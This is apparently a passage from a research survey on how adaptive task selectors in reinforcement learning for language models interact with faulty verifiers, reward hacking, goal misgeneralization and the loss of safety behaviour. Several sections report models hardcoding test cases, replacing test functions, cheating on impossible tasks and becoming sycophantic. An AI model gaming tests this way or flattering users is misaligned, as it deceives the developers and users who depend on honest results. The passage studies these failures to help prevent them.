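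In the sample used for training, 74% of the tasks that the original 9-billion-parameter model never solved had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved. A filter that drops never-solved tasks therefore discards many flawed ones, but those tasks almost never produced a gradient. With or without the filter, a fifth of the groups that produced a gradient came from flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved.

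About 26% of the distinct passing patches were wrong. The share stayed between 19% and 36% at every level of difficulty, measured by how often the model passed the task, so changing the target pass rate would not have avoided these false positives.

The researchers then trained the model on sets of 512 tasks. After training on the audited set, the model scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of bug fixing, than after training on the original set, and 2.7 points higher on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Replacing the never-solved tasks without an audit did not produce a similar gain. The benefit came mainly from removing tasks with false negatives. Adding tests that caught a quarter of the false positives did not detectably change the model's scores on new tasks, so false positives may do little harm in a run of this size.

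False negatives can also encourage exploits, because they leave the model with fewer honest ways to pass. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, includes nine programming problems whose tests reject some valid solutions. The three coding agents tested each hardcoded the test cases on two to four of these problems (22% to 44%), compared with 0% to 2% of 145 unambiguous ones. The gap is large, although nine problems is a small sample.

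Some developers use the model's own answers to find bad labels. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's paper on its reasoning model, kept maths problems of middling difficulty and also examined what the model answered when it failed. If its attempts consistently agree on an answer that contradicts the reference, the reference is more likely to be wrong. This check uses information that the pass rate leaves out, but it can't reveal false positives, since those count as successes.

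### Whether harder tasks lead to more hacking

Wrong labels explain how an exploit can earn reward, but not why a model would learn it when an honest solution is also available. Wong and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty in their coding environment, where a response can replace the test function. They built three training sets of 992 problems each. Before training, the model's average success rate was 20% on the hard set, 38% on the medium and 49% on the easy. Without a monitor, the model learned to hack in all ten runs on the hard set, but in only six of ten on the easy set. Hacking also emerged about 70 steps later on the easy set, on average.

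The evidence for the delay is stronger than that for the lower rate. If difficulty had no effect, a split at least as uneven as ten against six would still arise about 9% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). For the delay, the paper reports a p-value below 0.001. Still, hacking was also less frequent on easier data in the runs with monitors. When the researchers extended the easy runs from 400 to 800 steps, the hacking rate hardly changed, which suggests that the runs without hacking hadn't simply been stopped too early.

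GRPO's larger advantages for rare results offer a reason for both effects. Suppose that one rollout in a large group finds a hack that earns full reward, on a task where a share p of the other rollouts succeed honestly. Its advantage is:

√((1 − p)/p)

The advantage is about 2 at p = 0.2 and 1 at p = 0.49, so the first hacks on a typical hard problem are reinforced roughly twice as strongly as those on a problem with p = 0.49. At p = 0.02 the advantage would be 7. Wong and colleagues suggest that correct answers regularize training against hacking.

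Easier data helped reduce hacking in the medical environment. But in the biography environment, the researchers replaced the 500 hardest of 1,496 biographies with easier ones, which slightly increased hacking when a probe was the monitor. The difference may come from the rewards. A model that can solve a coding problem gains nothing by cheating, while inventing facts in a biography earns more reward than honesty even when the person is well known.

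These experiments used fixed training sets, whereas an adaptive selector could either delay hacking or encourage it. On the hard coding set, a selector that targets a 50% pass rate would at first favour the easier problems, which should delay hacking. A schedule that steadily lowers the target pass rate, like the one used for Nemotron 3 Nano, would move the model towards problems where the first hacks are reinforced more strongly. Once hacking starts, pass rates no longer measure how hard the problems are to solve honestly, so even the selector with the 50% target would begin to favour problems that the model passes about half the time by cheating.

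Tests of finished models also mostly find more hacking on harder tasks. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in text-based puzzles and made the puzzles harder in five steps, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Hacking rose with difficulty for most of the five models and three games. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), none of 13 models hacked less often when tasks were made harder but offered the same exploits. Some increases were tiny, such as from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the pattern across models is unlikely to be due to chance.

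*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) uses the measure closest to a selector's. It compares eight models on 20 coding tasks and finds that more models tend to attempt hacks on tasks with a higher standard deviation of reward. The two tasks that no model tried to hack were among those with the lowest deviation. Since learnability is the variance of a pass-or-fail reward, a learnability selector would favour the tasks that the most models try to hack.

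*ImpossibleBench* (2025) found the opposite. It changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions, so that any pass had to be a cheat, and models cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. This may be because hard tasks in a large codebase take more work to understand, even for a model that is cheating. Roth and colleagues kept the exploits available while making honest work harder, whereas the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* probably became harder to exploit as well as harder to solve. Both results fit the idea that cheating depends on how easy the exploit is compared with the honest solution. A pass rate doesn't measure the difficulty of each separately.

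### When many prompts accept the same wrong answer

So far, each task has had its own exploit. But a model uses the same weights for every task, so training on one can make a wrong answer more or less likely on others. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

Their tasks are the 64 multiplications of two digits from 2 to 9, and the model, a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, answers with one of the 100 two-digit strings. For each prompt, the verifier accepts the correct product and one particular wrong string. The researchers varied how many prompts share the same wrong string, from one to all 64. The verifier's false-positive rate stayed the same throughout, so counting its errors would not distinguish the conditions.

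They measured the *hack fraction*, the probability that a rewarded answer is wrong, averaged over prompts. The theoretical baseline is the original model's hack fraction. If training reaches the best policy under a penalty for drifting from the original model, it multiplies the probability of every rewarded answer to a given prompt by the same factor, so the ratio of wrong to right answers among the rewarded ones doesn't change.

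Actual training departed from this baseline in both directions. The original model's hack fraction was 0.128. After training, it averaged 0.025 when each wrong string worked on only one prompt, and 0.160 when the same string worked on all of them. True accuracy was 97% in the first case and 84% in the second.

A short calculation shows why. Let V be the pass rate, which for simplicity is the same on every prompt. A wrong answer h has an advantage of 1 − V on prompts that accept it and −V on prompts that reject it. How much each prompt matters depends on how likely the model is to give h there, and on how far a change on that prompt carries over to the prompt of interest. The second factor is the *kernel*, K, which measures the overlap between the gradients for h on the two prompts. Li and colleagues combine the two into a weighted share:

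S = (sum of K × π(h) over prompts that accept h) / (sum of K × π(h) over all prompts)

Here π(h) is the probability of answering h on each prompt. The net push on h is then proportional to:

S × (1 − V) − (1 − S) × V = S − V

Training makes the wrong answer more likely if its weighted share on prompts where the verifier accepts it exceeds the pass rate, and less likely if it doesn't. The pass rate usually rises during training, so the same error can become more common early on and less common later.

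To check that the effect comes from shared weights, the researchers gave each prompt its own copy of the model. The hack fraction no longer depended on how many prompts shared the error. The formula is only a rough guide, because it covers just one of several ways prompts affect each other, and the others are about as large. Over a training run, it correctly predicted the direction of the effect between prompts for 93% of averages over prompts but only 70% of individual prompts.

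The results also depend heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The table shows the change in hack fraction from the original model with Adam, a standard optimizer, averaged over ten seeds.

| Learning rate | Wrong string works on one prompt | Wrong string works on all prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| 0.001 | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
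| 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |

The right-hand column is always higher, so there is more hacking when errors are widely shared than when they are isolated. But the learning rate affects whether training increases or reduces hacking overall. The headline figure of 0.160, from the second row, is also unstable. The ten runs in that row ended between 0.02 and 0.56, and their median, 0.11, was below the original model's level. With GRPO in groups of eight, the rise was much clearer, at +0.663 when all prompts shared the error.

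This means that some verifier errors are more important to fix than others. In a further experiment, the verifier accepted two wrong strings for every prompt, one shared by all prompts and one unique to that prompt. Removing the shared string led to a true accuracy 8 points higher than removing all the unique ones, and 38 points higher at the next learning rate up, although both repairs removed the same number of errors. The verifier's reward stayed above 97% in both cases, so developers could not have detected the problem from the reward curve.

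### How a selector can tip the balance

Li and colleagues drew every prompt equally often. What follows extends their formula to a selector and isn't something they tested. A selector that draws a prompt more often multiplies that prompt's terms in the weighted share. Assume that all the kernel values are equal and that the model gives the wrong answer with the same probability everywhere. If a share c of prompts accept the error, and the selector draws each of them k times as often as the others, then:

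S = ck / (ck + 1 − c)

Suppose 10% of prompts accept the error and the selector gives them four times the usual weight. Then S, the share of sampled prompts that accept the error, is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or 31%, compared with 10% under uniform sampling. If the pass rate is 25%, training makes the error less frequent under uniform sampling but more frequent under the selector. In this example, any weight above three times the usual one makes the error more frequent.

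Assuming a single pass rate doesn't suit a selector that compares pass rates, but the result holds without that assumption. Suppose the accepting prompts have a pass rate of 0.5 and the rejecting prompts are mostly too hard, with a pass rate of 0.067. Learnability sampling then gives the accepting prompts four times the weight. Under uniform sampling, the upward push is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and the downward push is 0.9 × 0.067 = 0.06, so the error slowly declines. With learnability sampling, the upward push rises to 0.2 while the downward push stays at 0.06, so the error grows.

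If the rejecting prompts are mostly solved instead, with a pass rate of 0.933, learnability sampling gives the same fourfold weight. But the downward push is 0.84, so the error declines with or without the selector. Training pushes a wrong answer down much more on prompts where the model usually earns reward for other answers. If the formula holds for larger models, a selector is most likely to spread a shared error when most of the pool is still too hard for the model.

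### Evidence that models inherit their errors

The best evidence against this concern comes from an experiment with a test suite that developers actually use. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. One training version used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a newer suite with about 105 per task. Both versions had the same tasks, seeds and amount of training.

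About 15% of the rollouts rewarded under the original tests failed the newer ones. This share was the same at the start of training and stayed flat over 400 steps. It didn't grow in two other model families either, even when Zhang extended the runs to 800 steps, although the evidence from one family was too weak to rule out a moderate rise. The models also produced the typical wrong outputs before this training. On new problems, the model trained with the weaker tests scored 0.2 percentage points lower, and Zhang's analysis puts the likely upper limit of that gap at 0.75 points.

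The newer suite has faults too, so some of these rollouts were not real errors. Zhang checked all 2,821 of them in the first model family and confirmed that 48% were wrong code. Training was therefore rewarding many wrong programs without making them noticeably more common.

Li and colleagues suggest how this could fit their results. The errors that MBPP's tests accept differ from task to task, so no single wrong program works on many prompts, and their theory predicts little growth when that is so. Nobody has measured the weighted share for MBPP, so this is still a hypothesis. Their own model also behaved slightly differently, since it reduced isolated errors instead of merely keeping them.

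Errors can grow when the same verifier weakness affects many prompts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training in which a language model checks each response against a list of criteria. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The same style of answer may earn undeserved credit on many questions, which would make these errors more like Li and colleagues' shared string than like a gap in one task's tests. But the judge and the test suite differ in many other ways.

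Zhang's experiment also had no selector, and a selector could increase the number of rewarded errors even if the model never changed. On tasks where every passing solution in a preliminary sample was wrong, 77% of groups still had mixed rewards. A filter like *DAPO*'s would keep those groups, and a learnability selector might choose those tasks more often. False positives made up 46% of rewarded rollouts on tasks with known leaks and 2% on the rest. Sampling the leaky tasks twice as often would raise the overall share from about 15% to about 22%.

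Developers can find most of these tasks before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the original model and calculated how many of the solutions that passed the old tests failed the new ones. This score was a good predictor of which tasks would reward wrong code during training (rank correlation 0.80), and task difficulty explained almost none of the relationship. The method requires a second, stricter test suite. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) instead attacks the verifier directly, giving it invalid responses before training to see which ones it accepts.

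### Correcting the update with audits

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method can guarantee detection of a verifier's false positives from the training record alone. The proof compares two cases with the same verifier. In one, every accepted response is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so the prompts, rollouts, gradients and pass rates are identical. Any detection method must therefore report false positives equally often in both cases. A selector computes its scores from the same record, so more elaborate scores don't help unless the developers add outside knowledge about which answers are correct.

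The researchers add that knowledge through *audits*, in which someone checks whether an accepted response is really correct. They use the results to correct the model's update. Each accepted response is either correct or a hack, so the probability of acceptance is the sum of the two:

p = p_correct + p_hack

The simplest correction would subtract the gradient of p_hack from the update. That can also make correct responses less likely, because the two kinds often share features such as formatting. *Projected audit correction* avoids this as follows:

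1. Calculate the reward gradient g, which is the direction that raises p fastest.
2. Estimate the gradient of p_hack from the audited hacks.
3. Remove the part of the second gradient that points along g.
4. Subtract what remains from the update, multiplied by a strength λ.

The correction is now at right angles to g, so it has no immediate effect on p. It therefore raises p_correct by exactly as much as it lowers p_hack.

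Suppose a model has only two parameters, and p_correct has the gradient (0.2, 0) while p_hack has (0, 0.2). The reward gradient is their sum, (0.2, 0.2), and following it raises both probabilities at a rate of 0.04. The part of the hack gradient at right angles to the reward gradient is (−0.1, 0.1). Subtracting λ = 3 times that part from the reward gradient gives an update of (0.5, −0.1). Now p_correct rises at a rate of 0.10 and p_hack falls at 0.02, while the total acceptance probability still rises at 0.08. With λ between 0 and 2, p_hack would keep rising, though more slowly than p_correct.

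The researchers tested the method on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in its last two digits. After ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter of them.

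These effects are large, but they come from a task where one rule decides exactly which answers are hacks. The theory also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response, which is often false for software tasks. Zhang and colleagues found tests that reject correct fixes in 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks whose tests they judged.

The theory also explicitly leaves out curricula. It assumes a fixed mix of prompts, whereas a selector can change the average hacking rate just by changing which prompts it draws. Once the exploit in the task from the beginning of this section always works, a learnability selector stops drawing that task, and auditors who check only current rollouts get no more examples of the exploit to correct. They would have to keep sampling tasks that the selector no longer draws.

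## Safety behaviour that the selector does not measure

A selector that looks only at coding tasks can also change a model's safety behaviour, because both depend on the same weights. If s is the model's pass rate on a set of safety tests, one small update changes it by approximately:

change in s ≈ η × Σ w(pᵢ) (∇pᵢ · ∇s)

Here η is the size of the step, w(pᵢ) is the selector's weight on task i, and ∇pᵢ · ∇s is the overlap between the direction that improves the task and the direction that improves safety. Suppose a pool has two coding tasks with overlaps of +0.02 and −0.03. If the system draws them equally often, the average overlap is −0.005 and safety slowly declines. If the selector gives 70% of the draws to the task with the negative overlap, the average is −0.015 and safety declines three times as fast. With 70% on the other task, the average is +0.005 and safety improves. A selector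 that scores tasks by pass rate does not measure these overlaps, so it can help or harm safety without anyone intending it to.

### Rare situations and the wrong goal

Selection can help when the situations that teach the right behaviour are rare. Suppose a mouse learns to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is almost always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner earns nearly as much reward as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn either. If it learns to go to the corner, it will still run there skilfully when the cheese is somewhere else. This is *goal misgeneralization*. The model keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a *proxy goal*, one that earned similar reward in training, instead of the intended goal. A mouse that got lost in new mazes would have a different and usually less worrying problem.

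Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this maze to define two kinds of level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as when the cheese is in the corner. A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal earns a return on the intended goal that is more than C below the best possible. Only C-distinguishing levels give the mouse an incentive to abandon the corner. They make up a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels. All other levels are non-distinguishing.

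The researchers' first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, so the theorem covers any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal at deployment and satisfies both:

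V_train(π) ≥ max V_train − ε

V_deploy(π) < max V_deploy − βC

V is the average return on the intended goal. The theorem holds because a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. At deployment, it can lose more than C on a share β of the levels. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner comes within 0.01 of the best training score, yet it may fail almost every maze at deployment. The theorem shows that such a mouse can count as well trained, but not that training will produce one.

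The second theorem replaces average return with *minimax expected regret*. Under this objective, the best policy is the one whose expected regret is smallest on whichever mix of levels makes that regret largest. Write G(π; Λ) for the expected regret of policy π on a mix Λ. The theorem covers every policy that comes within ε of the best possible worst case:

max_Λ G(π; Λ) ≤ min_π′ max_Λ G(π′; Λ) + ε

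For any deployment mix of the same levels, such a policy satisfies:

V_deploy(π) ≥ max V_deploy − ε

The proof relies on the policy seeing the whole level. One policy could then act perfectly in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has an expected regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one at deployment. The mouse that ignores the cheese fails this test however rare the distinguishing levels are, because the worst mix can consist entirely of them.

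The same ε is a much stricter standard in the second theorem. A policy within 0.01 of the best average may fail completely in 1% of levels, while one within 0.01 of the best worst case must do almost perfectly in all of them. The theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a policy. It also assumes that the selector always finds the worst mix, and its bound weakens in proportion to how far the selector falls short. If the policy can't see the whole level, as with the hidden ice, the bound must also include the regret that no single policy could avoid.

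### Three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three mazes with a mouse:

- **Cheese in the Corner.** The mouse earns a reward for reaching the cheese, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner.
- **Cheese on a Dish.** The maze also contains a dish, which shares a square with the cheese in non-distinguishing levels. The proxy goal is to reach the dish.
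- **Keys and Chests.** The mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake wastes time on them.

The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the trained agents only on distinguishing levels. To teach the intended goal, random sampling needed a share of about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and in Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. Below those shares, the agents still did well on common levels and earned a lot of proxy reward on distinguishing ones, so they had learned the wrong goal rather than failed to learn. In Cheese on a Dish, much longer training made random sampling only slightly more robust.

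Regret-based selection worked with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of robust PLR and ACCEL that the researchers tried coped with 1%, and some coped with less. In nearly all settings, these selectors drew distinguishing levels more often than the pool contained them. A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose a mouse that always runs to the corner has a regret of 1 on distinguishing levels and 0.05 on the rest. If 1% of the pool is distinguishing and a selector samples in proportion to regret, their share of training is:

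0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

When the mouse learns to look for the cheese, its regret on these levels falls, and so does their share of training. Unlike in the icy road example, oversampling these rare levels doesn't distort the best policy, because the mouse can see where the cheese is.

Robust PLR can replay a distinguishing level only after the random generator has produced one, so its protection weakened as these levels became rarer. ACCEL can turn one useful level into several by editing it. In the main experiments, its edits never turned a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, but when the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL was able to prevent misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original pool. When given the true maximum return for every maze, ACCEL was robust in all three worlds at every positive share of distinguishing levels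 tested.

Without the true maximum, ACCEL did worse than random sampling in Keys and Chests, because the max-latest estimate underestimated regret in the distinguishing levels and the selector therefore didn't increase their share. The biased estimate seems to have hurt ACCEL even more than robust PLR, probably because ACCEL can more freely fill its buffer with variants of high-scoring levels. A more flexible selector can therefore make a faulty score more harmful.

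### The reward has to be right where it matters

Both the theory and the experiments assume that the reward favours the intended goal in distinguishing levels. If the reward in those levels mistakenly went to a mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that found the cheese would have high measured regret there. Regret-based selection would keep drawing these levels until the mouse preferred the corner and its measured regret fell to zero, and the second theorem would still hold, but for the wrong goal.

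Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such corner cases. This seems likely in coding tasks, because when the tests are faulty, the verifier rewards code that passes them even if it doesn't solve the problem. Developers would first need a better verifier for those tasks. They would also need a way to include situations in training where passing the tests and solving the problem require different behaviour.

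The selectors common in language model training may not provide this benefit even with a perfect reward. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a pass rate of 0 in mazes where the cheese is elsewhere. Those mazes have a regret of 1 but a learnability of 0, and *DAPO*'s filter would discard every group from them. These selectors favour distinguishing levels only while the mouse sometimes finds the cheese in them. This follows from the formulas, not from an experiment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that learnability-based methods had not been studied for goal misgeneralization.

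### When passed safety tasks leave the mix

Selection can cause harm when the model already behaves safely. *JT-Safe* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning pool that covers maths, coding, tool use and safety, with training concentrated on "challenging yet tractable problems". In a pool like this, a safety task that the model nearly always passes seems to waste rollouts.

Dropping the task has little effect at first. At a pass rate of 0.99, a group of eight rollouts has mixed results only 7.7% of the time, so the task rarely contributed a gradient. But the developers lose the chance to notice and correct a later decline. If the pass rate falls to 0.9 while the task is still in the training mix, 57% of groups have mixed results, and training pushes the rate back up. A larger decline produces a stronger correction.

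A simple calculation shows what happens without that correction. Let p be the model's pass rate on the safety task, so that its log-odds of passing are ln(p/(1 − p)). We assume that practice on the task raises the log-odds by p(1 − p) per step, as a plain policy gradient would in the simplest case, and that training on everything else lowers them by 0.02 per step. The two effects balance at a pass rate of about 0.98, and the pass rate stays there as long as the task remains in the mix. The table shows what happens if a selector then removes the task.

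| Steps since removal | Pass rate | Chance that eight rollouts would have mixed results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 15% |
| 50 | 0.95 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.87 | 68% |
| 200 | 0.47 | 99% |
| 300 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 400 | 0.02 | 12% |

For roughly the first 200 steps, the later the task is put back, the stronger the correction would be. After that the correction weakens, because the model gives fewer safe responses to reinforce. By step 400, practice would add less than 0.016 per step while other training subtracts 0.02, so returning the task at its old frequency would no longer stop the decline. These rates are invented, and a real decline might be far slower or might not happen, but the example shows why a late correction can fail even when an early one would have been easy.

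Selectors differ in how soon they would detect a decline on a task the model used to pass. *DAPO*'s filter keeps drawing passed tasks and discards only the groups in which all attempts still get the same result, so a declining task returns to the update automatically. The learnability algorithm of Rutherford and colleagues regularly scores a fresh random sample of tasks. A selector that updates a task's score only when it draws the task can keep an old score indefinitely, and INTELLECT-3's rule never checks a removed task again. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes an agent that operates graphical interfaces, avoids this problem by giving only part of each batch to the application domains where the agent is weak and drawing the rest in the original proportions.

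### Skills that the model stops practising

In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model with eight billion parameters and kept a queue of problems that it had solved eight times out of eight. When they retested these problems, the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%). This figure is less serious than it sounds, because a problem with a steady pass rate of 0.97 would also produce at least one failure in eight attempts 22% of the time, and would often have entered the queue by luck.

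A controlled comparison gives better evidence. Starting from the same checkpoint, the model reviewed the same solved problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. Compared with immediate review, longer delays left fewer problems that the model could still solve 16 times out of 16. Some of that gap may come from the extra practice in the immediate group. Either way, the model ended up less reliable on problems it stopped practising than on those it kept practising.

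Reviewing old problems took up only about 2% of the training prompts, but it raised average accuracy over eight benchmarks from 60.3% to 64.1% with plain GRPO and from 61.0% to 64.5% with DAPO. The gain was smaller with VCRL, an adaptive selector that favours problems with high reward variance, where accuracy rose from 63.4% to 65.0%. With plain GRPO, using the same 2% for randomly chosen earlier problems gave 62.9%, so about 70% of the gain did not depend on how the old problems were chosen. Increasing the review share to 10% gave only 62.8%.

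A system can forget in this way without an explicit selector, because GRPO in effect selects among prompts even when the system draws them uniformly. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the resulting training order. They saved the successful rollouts from GRPO runs and trained fresh copies of the original models to imitate them, either in their original order or shuffled, with the same data and amount of training. They then calculated the *unrecovered loss*, which is the gap between a model's best pass rate so far on a test problem and its current one, averaged over all test problems.

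The original order led to more unrecovered loss than the shuffled order in all six combinations of model and subject. For a small Llama model on coding, the loss was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The original order produced higher peaks on individual problems during training, but its final pass rate was 53.2%, compared with 57.0% for the shuffled order. Its final pass rate was lower in four of the six combinations, so the forgetting didn't always outweigh the faster learning.

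The loss of gradient on solved problems doesn't fully explain the forgetting. Shen and colleagues still saw similar forgetting when they kept the all-correct groups in the imitation data. Keeping a safety task in the training mix may therefore not be enough to preserve the behaviour, because the changing order of the other training data also matters.

One of their reinforcement learning runs resembles the last row of the table above. The model was solving cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits, and it forgot earlier puzzles so thoroughly that it stopped producing correct answers to them. The share of training puzzles that gave a gradient fell to zero, and test accuracy ended at 31.8%. A method that also trained on stored successful rollouts reached 58.6%. Developers could likewise store good responses to safety tasks, which would provide a training signal even after the model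 stopped producing such responses.

*AdaCuRL* (2025) supports the idea that harder tasks can interfere with easier ones. Its adaptive curriculum moves through buckets of increasing difficulty, and average rewards on earlier samples sometimes fell by the time the system revisited them. Revisiting old data also improved the results. In continued pretraining, where a model learns from new text, *Replay on Demand* (2026) describes a selector that adds more old data as forgetting appears. Old data reached 19% to 32% of the mix late in training. All of this evidence concerns knowledge and reasoning, and refusals might be more or less durable than either.

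### Whether safety declines in the same way

A direct test would be to train one model with an adaptive selector on a pool that contains safety tasks, train a control model on the base mix, and compare their safety throughout training. Existing studies cover parts of this experiment.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026), a small Gemma model trained for one pass on benign Portuguese data complied with four times as many adversarial prompts in Portuguese as the original model. The effect varied with the model, the training language and the test language, so a developer who tested only in English could miss much of it. The study used supervised fine-tuning on fixed data, with no adaptive selector. According to *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), the usual remedy is to add safety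 data, but adding a lot of it makes models refuse too much.

Reinforcement learning may erode safety less. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) presents reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a way to improve reasoning without degrading safety. One plausible reason is that the model learns from its own responses, and a well-behaved model seldom produces harmful ones to reinforce. If this result holds widely, the steady decline assumed in the table would be close to zero for many reasoning tasks, and dropping safety tasks the model already passes would matter much less. Some pools of tasks could still be unsafe, because some environments have rewards that favour harmful responses.

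Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) tested adaptive selectors in *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned a model in stages on general instructions, maths, code, reasoning and safety. At each stage, a selector used the current model to choose a quarter of the available data. They measured forgetting as the average drop, across previous stages, from the model's best earlier score.

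| How the selector chose examples | Score on the current stage | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.2 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 8.6 |
| Largest gradient | 62.4 | 9.4 |
| Greatest diversity | 59.5 | 4.3 |

The selectors based on loss and gradient looked best at the end of each stage but caused about twice as much forgetting as random selection. They tended to pick examples that pushed the weights in similar directions. One direction accounted for 63% of the variation in the updates with the gradient-based selector, compared with 31% for random selection. The paper's theoretical argument matches the formula at the start of this discussion. Two selectors can improve the current task equally and still affect another task differently, because the current score constrains only one direction of the update.

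This result is weaker evidence about safety than the list of stages suggests. Safety was the last stage, so no later training could make the model forget it, and the paper reports no separate safety score. The paper calls the model only "8B-class" and lists candidate datasets without saying which it used, so the direction of the result deserves more weight than the exact numbers. Yang and colleagues do find that the side effects are strongest when the next stage has little in common with the current one, such as maths followed by code or safety.

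### Keeping only a few safety examples

Keeping a small amount of safety data in the training mix may protect only a narrow range of behaviour. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, which also made it behave badly on unrelated questions. Adding about 300 examples of helpful and harmless answers didn't prevent this. Giving those examples more weight reduced the bad behaviour elsewhere but made the model worse at the task it was being trained on. Penalising the model for drifting from the original model's answers on the same examples gave a better balance. Safety examples mixed directly into the training data also worked better when they were more varied.

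Their other experiment connects lost safety tasks with goal misgeneralization. The researchers trained a small Gemma model on questions about greatest common divisors. In some, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked for confirmation. Every example was therefore non-distinguishing, because agreeing with the user and checking the answer gave the same response. After training, the model was better at maths but more *sycophantic*, meaning that it confirmed users' wrong answers even when it could produce the right ones. The sycophancy extended to other maths questions and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medical advice.

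A selector could produce the same gap by removing tasks in which the user is wrong, perhaps because the model always corrected the user at first. The remaining tasks would then no longer discourage agreement, even though nobody chose to teach it. Azarbal and colleagues also found that only examples of correcting users about greatest common divisors prevented sycophancy on those questions, while corrections about more distant subjects did not. So a developer who keeps a few safety tasks may need to match them closely to the main training tasks. This experiment's results varied a lot between its six training runs, and neither experiment had an adaptive selector.

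### The order and choice of safety data

Selection can also improve safety when the selected data are about safety. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of safe and unsafe responses to prefer the safe one. They scored each pair's difficulty by comparing the model's initial answer with the two responses. A pair was easy if that answer resembled the safe response more than the unsafe one. The table gives the share of harmful responses on three benchmarks, averaged over three models with eight or nine billion parameters.

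| Arrangement of the training pairs | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Random order | 23.5% |
| Easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages of rising difficulty, random within each | 19.1% |
| A growing pool that starts with the easiest pairs | 13.9% |
| Three stages, each with its own growing pool | 9.9% |

The staged methods also updated DPO's reference model, so order isn't the only difference between the rows. With a growing pool, easy pairs also come up more often overall because they are available from the start. The best arrangement lowered the success rate of five kinds of jailbreak attack from 37.4% to 20.9%.

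Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data rose by only 1.1 to 2.7 percentage points, depending on the model, while harmful responses on the outside benchmarks fell by more than half. A developer comparing the two arrangements by the usual accuracy score would have seen little difference between them.

Kumar and colleagues scored difficulty once, before training, so their curriculum was not adaptive. They also started with models whose built-in refusals had been removed. When they repeated the training on the normal versions, there were few harmful responses left to eliminate, and safety stayed the same or improved slightly. The large gains therefore show how much the arrangement of training data can matter when a model is learning to be safe, but they are weaker evidence of whether a selector would preserve safety that a model already has.

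The choice of examples can matter more than their number. In *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,400 examples, half selected to cover many kinds of risk and half based on harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals. A Llama 3.1 model trained on this set scored 82.3 on a measure that balances safety against over-refusal. The same model scored 79.4 when trained on 262,000 examples, and between 64 and 72 when trained on random sets of 2,400 from existing datasets. Two of those random sets made the model slightly safer than the selected set did, but also much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The researchers chose their data once and did not adapt it during training.

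### Environments that look alike

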